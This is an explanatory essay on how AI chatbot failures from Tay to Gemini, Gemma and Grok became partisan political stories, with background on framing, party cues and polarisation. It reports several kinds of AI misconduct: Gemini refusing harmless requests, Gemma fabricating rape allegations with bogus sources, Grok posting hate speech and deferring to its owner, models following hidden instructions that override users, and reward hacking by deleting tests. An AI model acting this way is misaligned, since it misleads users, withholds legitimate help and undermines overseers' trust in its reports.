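# How AI failures became partisan stories, and what that did to the politics of AI safety

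## What makes an AI failure a partisan story?

Most AI failures have no obvious politics, such as when a chatbot invents a court case or miscounts the days in a month. Since about 2023, though, Americans have argued over some AI failures much as they argue over school curricula. When Google's Gemini drew America's founders as Black, conservatives took the pictures as proof of "woke AI", their name for AI whose answers they think favour progressive views on race, sex and politics. When Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced offensive outbursts, many critics blamed Musk's own politics. The process by which people come to see an event or issue as belonging to one party's cause is called partisan coding.

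The output alone didn't establish either reading. Someone had to supply a cause and a culprit, and outsiders can rarely see why a chatbot behaved as it did.

### How a chatbot gets its behaviour

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. The developer first adjusts these numbers to make the model better at predicting the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. In the process, the model picks up facts and also the prejudices of the people who wrote the text. Axios' *AI safety's partisan battlefield* (2024) said that the internet is full of wonders and horrors, and that ChatGPT and its competitors reflected both.

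The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training that shapes how the model behaves. Typically, people write sample answers, or choose the better of two answers under the company's guidelines, and the developer trains the model to answer more like the examples they wrote or chose. A model's politeness and refusals come largely from this stage. Fine-tuning can also produce lopsided habits that no guideline called for, because the model generalises from the examples rather than from what their writers intended.

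Finally, the company writes a system prompt, which is ordinary text placed before each conversation to give the model standing instructions. Users normally do not see it. An employee can change it in minutes, and the change can reach every user at once.

These differences help engineers trace a failure. If a behaviour appears overnight and disappears when they restore the previous system prompt, the new prompt is the likely cause. A behaviour that persists without any system prompt points to training, and engineers can then check whether the model already showed it before fine-tuning. The user's request matters too, since people can coax a model into odd answers and a screenshot seldom shows the whole conversation. Only the company can run most of these checks, so everyone else has to guess the cause from the answer alone.

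Commercial pressure made some failures likely. Axios reported that retraining models to ground them in fact would have taken many months and a lot of money, so firms racing to release products added patchy "guardrails" against lies, bias and hate speech. These only partly worked, and setting them too strictly could cause a different embarrassing failure.

### Framing

People supply the missing explanation by framing the event, which means presenting it so that one cause, culprit and remedy stand out. In *Framing*, the political scientist Robert Entman (1993) described this as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them easier to notice and remember. A full frame includes a problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. Entman's example is the Cold War frame in American news, in which foreign civil wars were the problem, communist rebels were the cause, the moral judgement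 was condemnation of their "atheistic aggression", and the remedy was American support for the other side.

Wording alone can have a large effect on people's choices. Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. 72% preferred a programme that would save 200 people for certain to a gamble, but only 22% did when the experimenters described the same programme as one in which 400 people would die. Political frames are messier because rival speakers usually choose different facts as well as different words.

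Joe Allen applied the technique to AI in a speech to a hard-right audience in Dallas in September 2026. *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) reports that he called the data center an "incubator for algorithmic immigrants" that had "already broken out and invaded other companies". Allen presented a security failure as an immigration problem and left the audience to supply the remedy. The audience may not have accepted this framing, since Entman warns that a frame's presence in a text does not guarantee that it influences readers or listeners.

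To illustrate the four parts, suppose a chatbot writes a mild joke about men when asked but refuses to write one about women.

| | A conservative | A progressive | An engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Problem** | The chatbot applies one rule to men and another to women | A widely used product handles stereotypes crudely, and nobody outside can check how | The refusal depends on the group in the request, whatever the joke |
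| **Cause** | Staff who share one political outlook trained it into the product | Executives trained the model on web text full of abuse of women, then patched it in a hurry | The fine-tuning examples contain many refusals about women and few about men |
| **Judgement** | Unequal treatment is unfair, and worse when a powerful company hides it | Caution about a group that faces more abuse is reasonable; carelessness is not | Users cannot predict what the product will do |
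| **Remedy** | One rule for everyone, with the instructions made public | Independent audits of harm to each group before release | Test paired requests that differ only in the group, rebalance the examples, test again |

The conservative, the progressive and the engineer can agree on every word the chatbot produced. The conservative and the engineer may even be describing the same fact. If the people who rated answers marked down jokes about women more often, their outlook got into the model through the lopsided examples. Paired requests would reveal the lopsidedness but not whether anyone intended it. The conservative and the progressive disagree about whether fair treatment of two groups requires the same answer for both, and no test of the model can settle that. The engineer's account is also a frame, because it leaves out who chose the examples.

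### Elite cues and issue ownership

Few people will look into a chatbot's fine-tuning, and most will hear of an incident from somebody they already trust. An elite cue is a signal from a party leader or trusted commentator to supporters about what to think of an issue. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* cites work by Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope, who found in 2019 that partisans moved in a liberal or a conservative direction depending on which position they heard a party leader had taken.

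Party cues have limits, though. In an experiment that LSE (2019) described on its blog, Democrats accepted whichever side of a choice between sales and income taxes their party endorsed, until the researchers told them that sales taxes fall hardest on the poor. Republicans did much the same on preschool policy. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) reports two large experiments in which information about the policy weakened the effect of party cues, but thinking harder by itself did not.

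This gives only some reason to expect party cues to have a strong effect on opinion about AI, where few voters know the details. Tappin (2023), in *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects*, tested 34 American policy issues and found that the effect varied widely across them, so a result about taxes is weak evidence about chatbots.

Issue ownership is the public's belief that one party handles an issue better than the other. Pollsters measure it by asking which party would handle a given problem best (*Three concepts of issue competence*). Americans have traditionally favoured Democrats on education, welfare and civil rights, and Republicans on defence and crime. *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study* (Petrocik, 1996) found that candidates from 1960 to 1992 stressed different sets of problems and that election results followed the problems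 on voters' minds. Each party therefore has a motive to describe a new issue as a case of something it already owns, so it suits Democrats to describe an AI failure as discrimination and Republicans to describe the same failure as a security lapse.

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, found this in state legislatures. Between 2019 and 2022, sponsors of AI bills often won votes from both parties, partly because neither party yet owned AI. Sponsors could attach a bill to whichever policy area was least contentious, a tactic the researchers call "subsystem shopping". This became harder as AI became tied to areas that one party already owned. AI as a whole may still belong to neither party. In *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’*, a left-populist essay from September 2026, Winsor (2026) complained that neither party had claimed the issue and that Democrats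 were wasting an obvious opportunity.

### Party gaps and polarisation

The party gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give a particular answer to a survey question. If 60% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans want stricter rules for AI, the gap is 10 points. If the figures two years later are 75% and 65%, support has risen 15 points in both parties and the gap is still 10. If they are instead 75% and 50%, the gap has grown to 25. Polarisation means that the gap widens over time, so only the second case counts as polarisation.

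Small changes in the gap between the parties are hard to detect. A survey of 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans measures that gap to within about six points either way when opinion is fairly evenly split. The margin for a change between two such surveys is about nine points, so a move from 10 to 15 points could easily be chance.

Researchers often call any gap between the parties "polarization", which makes it easy to confuse a gap with a widening one. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) uses the word for its finding that Republican local officials supported AI regulation less than Democratic ones did. Yet its two surveys, from 2022 and 2023, gave some sign that the difference was shrinking, and by the second a majority of the Republicans favoured regulation. The parties also differed less over what AI would do than over what government should do about it.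 Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reported on a survey of about 6,000 American and Canadian adults whose beliefs about AI's economic effects lined up with their politics. That is good evidence of a gap, but a single survey cannot show whether the gap is widening.

### From incident to law

The claim that partisan stories about AI failures changed American politics needs separate evidence for each of four steps: an incident occurs, partisans frame it, their framing changes public opinion, and public opinion changes the law.

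To show that an incident led to a partisan frame, a researcher needs a technical record of what the system did and a systematic comparison of how left-leaning and right-leaning outlets described it. The comparison should include failures that never became partisan stories, not only those that did.

Experiments are needed to test whether framing changes opinion, because a widening party gap could have several causes. The party gap in American attitudes to vaccines, for example, grew substantially during the 2010s, and researchers still dispute whether elite cues or differences in how partisans process information drove it, according to *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026). The study randomly assigned people to read information about a novel vaccine, misinformation about it, or misinformation followed by a correction. Random assignment makes the groups alike in everything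 except what they read, and because the vaccine was novel, nobody could have absorbed a party line on it beforehand. Even a clean result shows only that a message can move opinion among people who have to read it, not that it did so in the country at large.

To study the last link, researchers have to follow particular bills through drafts, testimony and votes. Jacobson and colleagues did this with four case studies from Idaho, Colorado and Illinois, alongside a survey of 129 state legislators (about 2% of those invited). They list four triggers that can make a new issue partisan: rival definitions of the problem, the choice of policy tools, the groups that take part, and the policy area a bill falls under. Framing most directly affects how the problem is defined. Legislators can also split over the size of a fine or the role of a regulator even when no chatbot has failed.

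Timing alone is weak evidence for any of these links. A scandal in February and a bill in May fit the chain, but the dates would be the same if the sponsor had drafted the bill in January and used the scandal to sell it. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports, for example, that every candidate targeted by two AI-populist campaign groups lost in the November 2026 midterms. But most of the targets were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Gage cautions that the effect of the groups' money is hard to separate from the Democratic wave.

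### Factions that cut across the parties

AI politics has divisions within parties as well as between them. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* (2026) describes a split among Republicans. On one side are technology investors such as Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, who expect AI to bring cures and rapid growth and believe the US is in a race with China. They favour preemption, in which federal law or policy blocks or overrides state laws on the same subject. They are few, but they have money and access to the White House. On the other side are religious conservatives and the populists of Donald Trump's MAGA ("Make America Great Again") movement, including Senator Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist. They fear for jobs, children and local communities, and distrust Big Tech. Most elected Republicans are somewhere between the two groups. They are generally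 friendly to business and not very engaged with the issue.

In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the Institute for Family Studies, Toscano and Stone (2026) accused Republican leaders of trying to "jam" preemption into must-pass bills.

Three more factions draw mostly on people outside the Republican party. AI safety advocates believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic and want binding rules for the companies that build frontier models, the most capable of their time. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces them to the Extropians, a 1990s mailing list of technology enthusiasts where a teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky became prominent. AI ethics advocates focus on existing harms, such as biased software in policing and lending. The two groups have long competed for attention. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*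 (2023) contrasted people worried about far-future risks with people alarmed by the chatbots and deepfakes of the time. Left populists care most about who controls AI. Gage reports that they want to make the industry's money toxic and to make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry.

Populists of the left and right often end up on the same side. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both called for more oversight of AI (Hale 2026, *Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump ally Steve Bannon unite*). Their reasons overlap despite their party differences, since both distrust concentrated private power.

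### What each faction means by "safety"

Almost everybody in these disputes claims to want safe AI, but they mean different things by it. Gage lists the meanings in *AI Factions*, the September edition of the same guide. Safety advocates mean preventing human extinction, ethics advocates mean protecting people from bias and discrimination, and MAGA populists mean keeping children safe. Technology investors on the right see the word as a cover for regulatory capture, in which established companies use rules to shut out competitors. Gage gives no separate meaning for left populists, who talk instead about "accountability", meaning antitrust cases and subpoenas.

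Some of the confusion about what "AI safety" means was deliberate. A former research director at Britain's AI Security Institute recalls in *Alignment and safety part one* that researchers worried about extinction adopted the term around 2015 to make their concern respectable by grouping it with ordinary problems such as self-driving car crashes. This worked so well that some of them later needed a new term, "AI existential safety", for their original meaning. Philosophers have not settled the field's boundary either, and *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds no consensus on which research belongs to it.

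Outsiders then attached their own meanings to "safety". Axios credits Musk with leading an effort to make it mean removing limits on what AI may say, on the ground that training a model to avoid offence trains it to lie. The Dossier's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence* goes further and treats the whole movement as a cover for progressive indoctrination. Some on the left are suspicious too. Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* argues that calls for safety can narrow debate by turning demands for structural change into administrative projects.

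A survey's wording may therefore affect the party gap it finds. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) predicted that Republicans would oppose moderating AI content for "bias mitigation" but would accept more moderation for safety, which fits conservative ideas of security and protection. If that prediction is right, two polls about restrictions on the same chatbot could find quite different party gaps when one mentions bias and the other safety.

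## How did "woke AI" become a conservative cause?

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and apologised for it two days later. Tay's designers wanted it to sound like a good-natured young American woman. Within hours it was repeating users' racist remarks, and it soon produced its own. A Microsoft spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* blamed "a coordinated effort by some users".

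There is little sign that Microsoft's racist chatbot, Tay, became a partisan issue in 2016, even though it was a presidential election year. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, covered it as a research project that had gone wrong and embarrassed the company. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* cites a Guardian column whose headline described a "racist hijacking" and an internet that "teems with hate". These accounts blamed Microsoft and anonymous internet users. They are only a few headlines, so there may have been partisan readings elsewhere.

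People began to interpret Tay in left-right terms later, after ChatGPT had arrived and chatbots were being sorted into left and right. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) cites how readily Tay picked up "anti-liberal behaviour" as a sign that text from the internet leans conservative.

### Poems about Trump and Biden

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with safeguards meant to stop it from repeating racism and sexism, as Tay had done. Two weeks later its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that users were coaxing offensive answers out of it and then taking offence. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, objected to the safeguards. He replied to Altman that it was "deadly" to train AI to be "woke – in other words, lie" (Prakash, 2023, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls Elon Musk a 'jerk'*).

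The complaints soon became more concrete, as users found that ChatGPT refused to write a poem admiring Donald Trump but wrote one about Joe Biden. One post showing such a pair drew 29 million views. An editor got the same result on 31 January 2023 for AllSides' *Biased AI?*, and reporters confirmed the Trump refusal for Fox Business' *ChatGPT 'woke bias'*. Fox News reported that a Daily Wire writer found ChatGPT would write a story in which Biden beat Trump in a debate but not one in which Trump won. According to The Daily Beast, the Fox host Laura Ingraham presented the poems to a national audience and warned that ChatGPT was becoming "another tool of the Left".

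These were fairly good tests. The two requests differed only in the name, so a leading prompt couldn't explain the result, and several people got the same result independently. The tests showed unequal treatment but not its cause. Semafor's *ChatGPT's creators can't figure out why it won't talk about Trump* separated two accusations conservatives were making: that OpenAI's staff had deliberately blocked certain requests, and that they had programmed the answers ChatGPT did give to lean left.

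People at OpenAI told Semafor that the company had never made a rule about Trump. Semafor suggested that the model may have learned to avoid him during fine-tuning, because the people who graded ChatGPT's answers would have marked down inflammatory text, and much of the text about Trump on the internet is inflammatory. This is plausible, though the denial came from insiders with a product to defend. But Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told The College Fix that the original ChatGPT had been more neutral and that OpenAI "deliberately retrained it to hew to left-wing ideology".

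OpenAI conceded part of the complaint. In February 2023, the company said that ChatGPT sometimes refused requests it should have accepted, and promised to reduce both "glaring and subtle biases" (Bass 2023). Brookings' *The politics of AI* still found the Trump refusal in mid-April but not in early May. Chatbot answers vary randomly, so one changed answer is weak evidence that OpenAI had changed something, but testers had been getting refusals since January, which makes a change more likely.

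Musk also had a business interest. By February 2023 he was approaching researchers about a rival company, and that month he posted that the world needed a "TruthGPT". TIME reported that experts found his plan to combat "woke AI" "ludicrous".

### The Gemini pictures

The ChatGPT complaints circulated mostly among people who already followed the subject. Google's Gemini gave the cause its most famous example a year later.

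In early February 2024 Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot. A former Google employee then posted that it was "embarrassingly hard" to make Gemini acknowledge that white people exist. His requests for "a Swedish woman" and "an American woman" had returned almost entirely women of colour. According to The Verge's *Google apologizes for "missing the mark" after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* (2024), right-wing accounts took up the theme, asked for historical figures and got America's founders as people of colour. Others got female popes and Black or Asian German soldiers from the Nazi era. Gemini refused some users' explicit requests for white people.

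By the time The Verge's reporters tried their own prompts, "the Founding Fathers" returned mostly white men. But "a US senator from the 1800s" returned what appeared to be Black and Native American women, although no woman entered the Senate until 1922.

Google paused the generation of images of people on 22 February. The next day Raghavan, a senior vice president, apologised in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) and described two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, which makes sense for a request such as "someone walking a dog", but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless requests as sensitive. The first fault explains the images of Black founders, and the second explains the refusals. Raghavan wrote that Google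 had not wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any group.

This explanation, which an Associated Press report in Newsday called "partial", left out how the tuning worked. Journalists and users worked out a likely answer. When someone asked for a picture, Gemini's language model first rewrote the request and then sent it to a separate image model. The Dispatch, a right-of-centre magazine, quoted hidden instructions to include different genders and ethnicities wherever the user had not specified them, and not to mention these guidelines. A request for "the founding fathers" would therefore reach the image model as a request for, say, a South Asian founding father. The image model drew what it received, and no earlier step checked whether the gender and ethnicity of the people requested were already a matter of historical record.

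Google was trying to fix a real problem. Image generators reproduce the stereotypes in their training pictures, and The Verge cited a Washington Post test in which requests for "a productive person" produced only white people, nearly all of them men. The crude remedy of adding diversity terms to image requests was common, and OpenAI had used it since July 2022. Meta's image generator also drew founding fathers as people of colour, as *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (2024) shows. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) tested several companies' language models on rewriting image requests to avoid bias. Most handled history correctly, but the French company Mistral's model turned three of four kings of England into women, and ChatGPT's rewrite specified a female pope. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) starts from the Gemini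 episode and proposes a test that penalises an image generator both for too little diversity and for diversity where the context rules it out.

### How the pictures became political

Gemini's pictures could have supported a left-wing complaint. The Verge's reporter argued that depicting Black and Native American women in the 19th-century Senate "ends up erasing a real history of race and gender discrimination". That reading never caught on, while the conservative one was simpler and was promoted by prominent people. The Fox host Jesse Watters posted that Gemini "hates white people", as Fortune (2024) reported. Musk wrote that Google had exposed its "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming", and added that a senior Google executive had spent an hour on the phone promising him a fix. DiResta's *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* quotes both posts. According to Platformer's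 *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*, conservatives who had long suspected technology companies of working against them now had "concrete evidence".

Critics then turned to Gemini's written answers. Users reported that it would not say whether Musk's memes or Adolf Hitler had done more harm, and that it declined to draft a job advertisement for an oil company. The Hitler question was a trap that invited hedging about an absurd comparison, but hedging was still a bad answer. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff on 27 February that some responses had "shown bias" and were "completely unacceptable". Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (2024) published the memo with its reporter's opinion that the affair "isn't really about bias" and came from technical errors in fine-tuning, but conservatives could now cite Pichai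 to argue otherwise.

Elected officials joined the criticism. On 28 February, Montana's Republican attorney general, Austin Knudsen, wrote to Google that it appeared to have "deliberately intended to provide inaccurate information" that suited its politics (Montana Department of Justice, 2024). If so, he argued, Google's promise of "high-quality and accurate" information might break consumer protection law. Knudsen also suspected pressure from the Biden administration. He pointed to its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which asked developers to check their systems for harm to a list of groups that left out white people and men. He wrongly placed the Blueprint after a White House meeting with Google in May 2023, when the White House had in fact published it in October 2022. He also suspected Chinese pressure, because Gemini had refused to answer a question about the Tiananmen Square massacre.

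Three Republican senators, Cynthia Lummis, Mike Lee and J.D. Vance, took a milder tone in a June letter (Office of Senator Lummis, 2024). They asked whether Google would put "factual accuracy over ideological viewpoints" in training, and did not allege a plot. Vance became vice president seven months later.

The strength of the charge depends on what Google is accused of intending. If the hidden text is genuine, somebody at Google chose to diversify pictures without telling users, and conservatives are right to call that a value judgement. It is much less likely that anybody wanted pictures of Black Nazi soldiers, which embarrassed the company. Similar mistakes at other companies also suggest that the method was flawed. A conservative can reply that the companies made the same mistake because their staff share an outlook, and that a team with more varied politics would have tested the prompt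 "the founding fathers" before release. Nothing Google published about its testing settles whether that is true.

### Musk's argument about truth and danger

Musk went further, claiming that "woke" training could one day kill people. In February 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that an AI ordered to produce only diverse outcomes might decide there were too many white men in power and execute them, according to the raw transcript in PolitiQuote's *If you program an AI and say like, like the only acceptable…*. SPORTbible quoted a fuller version he gave on the same show that October. If developers taught an AI that nothing is worse than misgendering someone, he argued, and the AI became all-powerful, it could eliminate all humans to guarantee that nobody is ever misgendered.

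The logic is sound as far as it goes, and AI safety researchers have used the same kind of argument for years. They call the problem a misspecified goal, meaning that the developer sets a target that stands in for what people want, and a capable system hits the target in a way nobody wanted. In Musk's example, suppose the AI minimises *m* + *wd*, where *m* is the number of misgenderings, *d* the number of deaths and *w* the weight given to each death. Killing all *N* people now alive adds *wN* to this total and prevents the *M* misgenderings that would otherwise occur among them. Killing everyone therefore lowers the total only if *w* is smaller than *M*/*N*, the average number of misgenderings per person. This calculation would lead the AI to kill everyone if deaths had no weight, but not if each death counted as much as a million misgenderings.

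The danger in the formula comes from putting one goal above everything else, whatever the goal's politics. An AI that minimised spam or traffic accidents and gave no weight to deaths would reach the same conclusion, and a conservative goal pursued that way would be just as deadly.

Musk's argument also needs evidence that companies are building such goals into their models. He told Rogan that ChatGPT and Gemini had once rated misgendering Caitlyn Jenner, a prominent transgender woman, as worse than a nuclear war that killed everyone. The 2024 exchange that set off the row was slightly different. A user asked Gemini whether it would misgender Jenner to stop a nuclear apocalypse, and Gemini answered no, according to Thalen's *Elon Musk freaks over Google AI's 'woke' refusal to misgender Caitlyn Jenner*. That answer is foolish, but it expresses a rule against doing something oneself. A pacifist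 who refuses to kill even to prevent a massacre isn't trying to minimise killings in the world, and the refusal gives the pacifist no reason to attack potential murderers. Musk's scenario requires an AI with the goal of minimising misgendering, and a refusal is weak evidence of that goal. The Daily Dot found that Grok, which Musk had promoted as the anti-woke alternative, gave nearly the same answer when asked.

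Musk's remedy is to make AI "maximally truth-seeking". In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an AI required to say things it does not believe, or to reason from contradictory axioms, could "go insane and do terrible things". His example was HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which had orders to take the astronauts to an alien monolith and to keep its nature secret from them, and concluded that it should deliver them dead.

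Patel objected that accurate beliefs do not guarantee good aims. Physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union discovered true things about nature, but nobody would have wanted them to gain ever more power for that reason. He also raised reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by cheating, for instance by deleting the test its code was supposed to pass. Reward hacking has nothing to do with politics, and Patel said the problem "seems more general". Musk answered that "reality is the best verifier", because a badly designed rocket blows up. Patel replied that an AI could respect the laws of physics and still deceive people about what it had done. Musk had no good answer beyond saying that humans already fool one another all the time, though he went on to argue for better tools to trace a model's errors and attempts at deception.

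"Truth" is also a poor guide to many of the disputed answers. A model can look up whether George Washington was white, but not whether misgendering is ever justified, which is a question of values. Musk's worry about teaching a model to deceive is reasonable, and safety researchers share it, but it applies only when the model has reason to think that what it says is false.

A more modest version of the argument survives these objections. Google wrote a rule with a sensible purpose, failed to foresee its effects, and released the result to the public. A company that makes such mistakes with pictures may make them with systems that can do far more damage. Two articles made this point without relying on a murderous AI. *Should We Fear the Woke A.I* (2024), a column in The New York Times, observed that the Gemini affair becomes "less amusing" the more seriously one takes the industry's hope of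 building something godlike. The Dispatch treated the affair as a case of the alignment problem, which is both technical (how to make a model follow human values) and political (whose values those should be).

### Gemma's invented accusation

Monika Malik, an AI engineer at AT&T, said in *Is Your Chatbot Really 'Woke'?* (Becher, 2025) that "woke AI" was a political frame rather than a technical term. But the Trump administration had already written the term into federal purchasing rules, as *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) describes. Conservatives also began to allege bias in quite different kinds of failures.

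At a Senate hearing on 29 October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, raised false claims generated by Gemma, a Google model that developers can download and build on. The claims were that the conservative activist Robby Starbuck had been accused of child rape and that Blackburn had defended him. In a letter the next day, Blackburn (2025) added a case about herself. Asked "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?", Gemma described an allegation of sexual misconduct during a 1987 state senate campaign. There was no such allegation, and the campaign took place in 1998. Gemma's links to supposedly supporting news articles led to error pages or unrelated stories.

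Gemma's answer was a serious fabrication. The question was somewhat leading, since it named a person and a crime, but the correct answer was still no. Google's representative at the hearing called such "hallucinations" a known problem with language models. Blackburn saw "a consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures", whether intentional or a product of biased training data. Two conservative victims are too few to establish that pattern. Someone would have to ask Gemma the same question about all 100 senators and check whether it falsely attributed crimes to Republicans more often than to Democrats.

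Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers, but Blackburn wasn't satisfied. In a second letter, summarised in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025), she pointed out that Gemini did not invent an accusation when asked the same question. She took this as proof that Google knew how to prevent the harm and had released Gemma without the safeguards. The difference between the models is reasonable evidence of carelessness, but it fits poorly with the charge of bias, because a company that wanted to smear conservatives would presumably have used Gemini, its flagship product.

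### The hate-speech list

The author Wynton Hall made a more directly political claim in March 2026, while promoting a book about AI and power. He had asked Gemini's "deep research" function, which searches the web and writes a report, to identify senators whose statements violated Gemini's hate speech policies. It named several Republicans and no Democrats. Murray (2026), in *Google Gemini declares only GOP senators violate hate speech policy, zero Democrats*, reported that Fox News Digital had reviewed a screen recording but did not print the full prompt. Google did not immediately comment.

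The recording is good evidence that Gemini produced the list, but weaker evidence of slant, because the request presupposed that some senators had broken the policy. Hate speech policies typically cover attacks on particular groups, including transgender people, and Republican senators have campaigned on transgender issues far more than Democrats have. A lopsided list could follow from the policy's definitions even if Gemini applied them evenly. Murray's counterexamples were a congressman who said that Trump must be "eliminated" and a Texas politician who made a throat-slashing gesture. They don't supply the missing evidence of slant, because neither politician was a senator and both cases concerned violent language rather than hatred of a group.

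One detail that does favour Hall is that Gemini listed Senator Tom Cotton for cosponsoring a bill to keep transgender students out of certain sports. A bill is not a statement, and treating an ordinary Republican policy position as hate speech is the kind of slant conservatives complain about. To find out whether Gemini does this regularly, a researcher could remove the names from several hundred statements by senators of both parties and have Gemini judge each separately against the same written policy.

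## How did Grok's failures come to be read as a problem of the right?

Musk promoted Grok as the alternative to "woke AI", and people judged its failures against that promise. From the outset, xAI marketed it as a chatbot that would "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) quotes that line from a later lawsuit. *AI’s Political Architecture* reports that Musk also vowed to make Grok "politically neutral". A company can make a chatbot refuse fewer requests without making it neutral, and the reverse.

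Grok's owner, Elon Musk, was widely known, while few people could name anyone who had tuned Gemini. Musk had spent heavily to elect Trump in 2024 and worked in his administration until the end of May 2025, so people looking for a political culprit could easily blame him.

### The "white genocide" replies

On 14 May 2025, Grok's account on X, Musk's social network, began answering unrelated questions by talking about "white genocide" in South Africa, the false claim that the country's white minority faces organised extermination. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reported that a baseball podcast got such a reply when it asked about a player's statistics. A user who posted a video of a kitten playing with water got one too. DiResta noted that Grok also told users the claim was highly contentious, and that the replies began just as Trump announced refugee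 status for a group of white South African farmers.

The episode lasted a few hours. xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Neowin reported that the change had bypassed the company's review process and that xAI did not reveal who was responsible. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

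The technical part of this explanation is convincing, because a changed system prompt would explain why a question about baseball triggered the behaviour and why it stopped within hours. But it doesn't identify who made the change or why. Musk was an obvious suspect, since he had accused South Africa's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people", according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. One of Grok's replies to a user included the claim that its "creators at xAI" had instructed it to raise the topic. A model's system prompt is part of its input, so the reply is some evidence, but models also generate false explanations that fit a leading question.

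xAI had given a similar excuse three months earlier. In February, users found that someone had instructed Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation, and the company blamed an unauthorised change then too, as The Decoder (2025) pointed out. Both changes suited the owner's views. That is what one would expect if Musk had ordered them, but also if employees were trying to please him.

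DiResta saw an irony in the May episode because Musk had himself accused Google of imposing a political bias on a chatbot. The comparison is fair in terms of method, since in both cases someone at the company wrote an instruction, hidden from users, that overrode their requests.

### "MechaHitler"

In June 2025, Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media". On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved it significantly. PolitiFact reported that xAI added instructions to Grok's published prompts that weekend to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

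On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and called itself "MechaHitler", the name of a villain in an old video game. It also joked that if Musk "mindwipes me tonight, at least I'll die based". The Post Millennial, a conservative site, reported the joke, called the posts an "antisemitic malfunction" and did not defend them.

xAI removed the instruction about political incorrectness the same day, and four days later apologised for Grok's "horrific behavior". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported its explanation. An update had brought "deprecated" code, meaning code the company had meant to retire, back into use for 16 hours. xAI said that the fault lay in software that feeds the chatbot and not in the language model.

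Engineers had removed parts of the system one at a time and checked whether the fault remained. They blamed three lines of instructions, which Willison (2025) reproduced. The first told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and be engaging. Grok therefore had instructions to match the tone of a hateful post without worrying about giving offence. xAI admitted that the lines had led Grok to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread.

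This account is more detailed than the one Google gave of Gemini, and it explains well why the worst replies appeared in conversations that were already ugly. It doesn't fully clear the company of blame. Someone at xAI wrote the retired lines, and they pushed Grok in the same direction as the instructions xAI had just deliberately published. The language model must also have contributed, since a prompt can only bring out what training has put there. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, similarly suggested in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that the new instructions had encouraged Grok to reproduce the toxic parts of its training text.

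Musk's explanation, in a post quoted by Maginative, was that the internet holds "a vast mountain of left-wing bullshit", a much smaller right-wing one, and not much in between. If he is right, a developer who pushes a model away from the left-wing material may push it into the right-wing material. Survey respondents judged Grok the most left-leaning of the major models on contested policy questions, so it could lean left by default and still produce Nazi slogans after a few careless lines.

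A few days later, a new version, Grok 4, showed Musk's influence in a stranger way. When asked "What do you think?", it reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that its answer would match the company's. According to Willison, xAI told it in the system prompt to rely on its own "independent analysis". Grok could defer to Musk without being ordered to, because it had inferred that it was his product.

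Reactions abroad to the July posts did not follow American party lines. Poland complained to the European Commission about offensive remarks on Polish politicians, and Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after it insulted President Erdogan.

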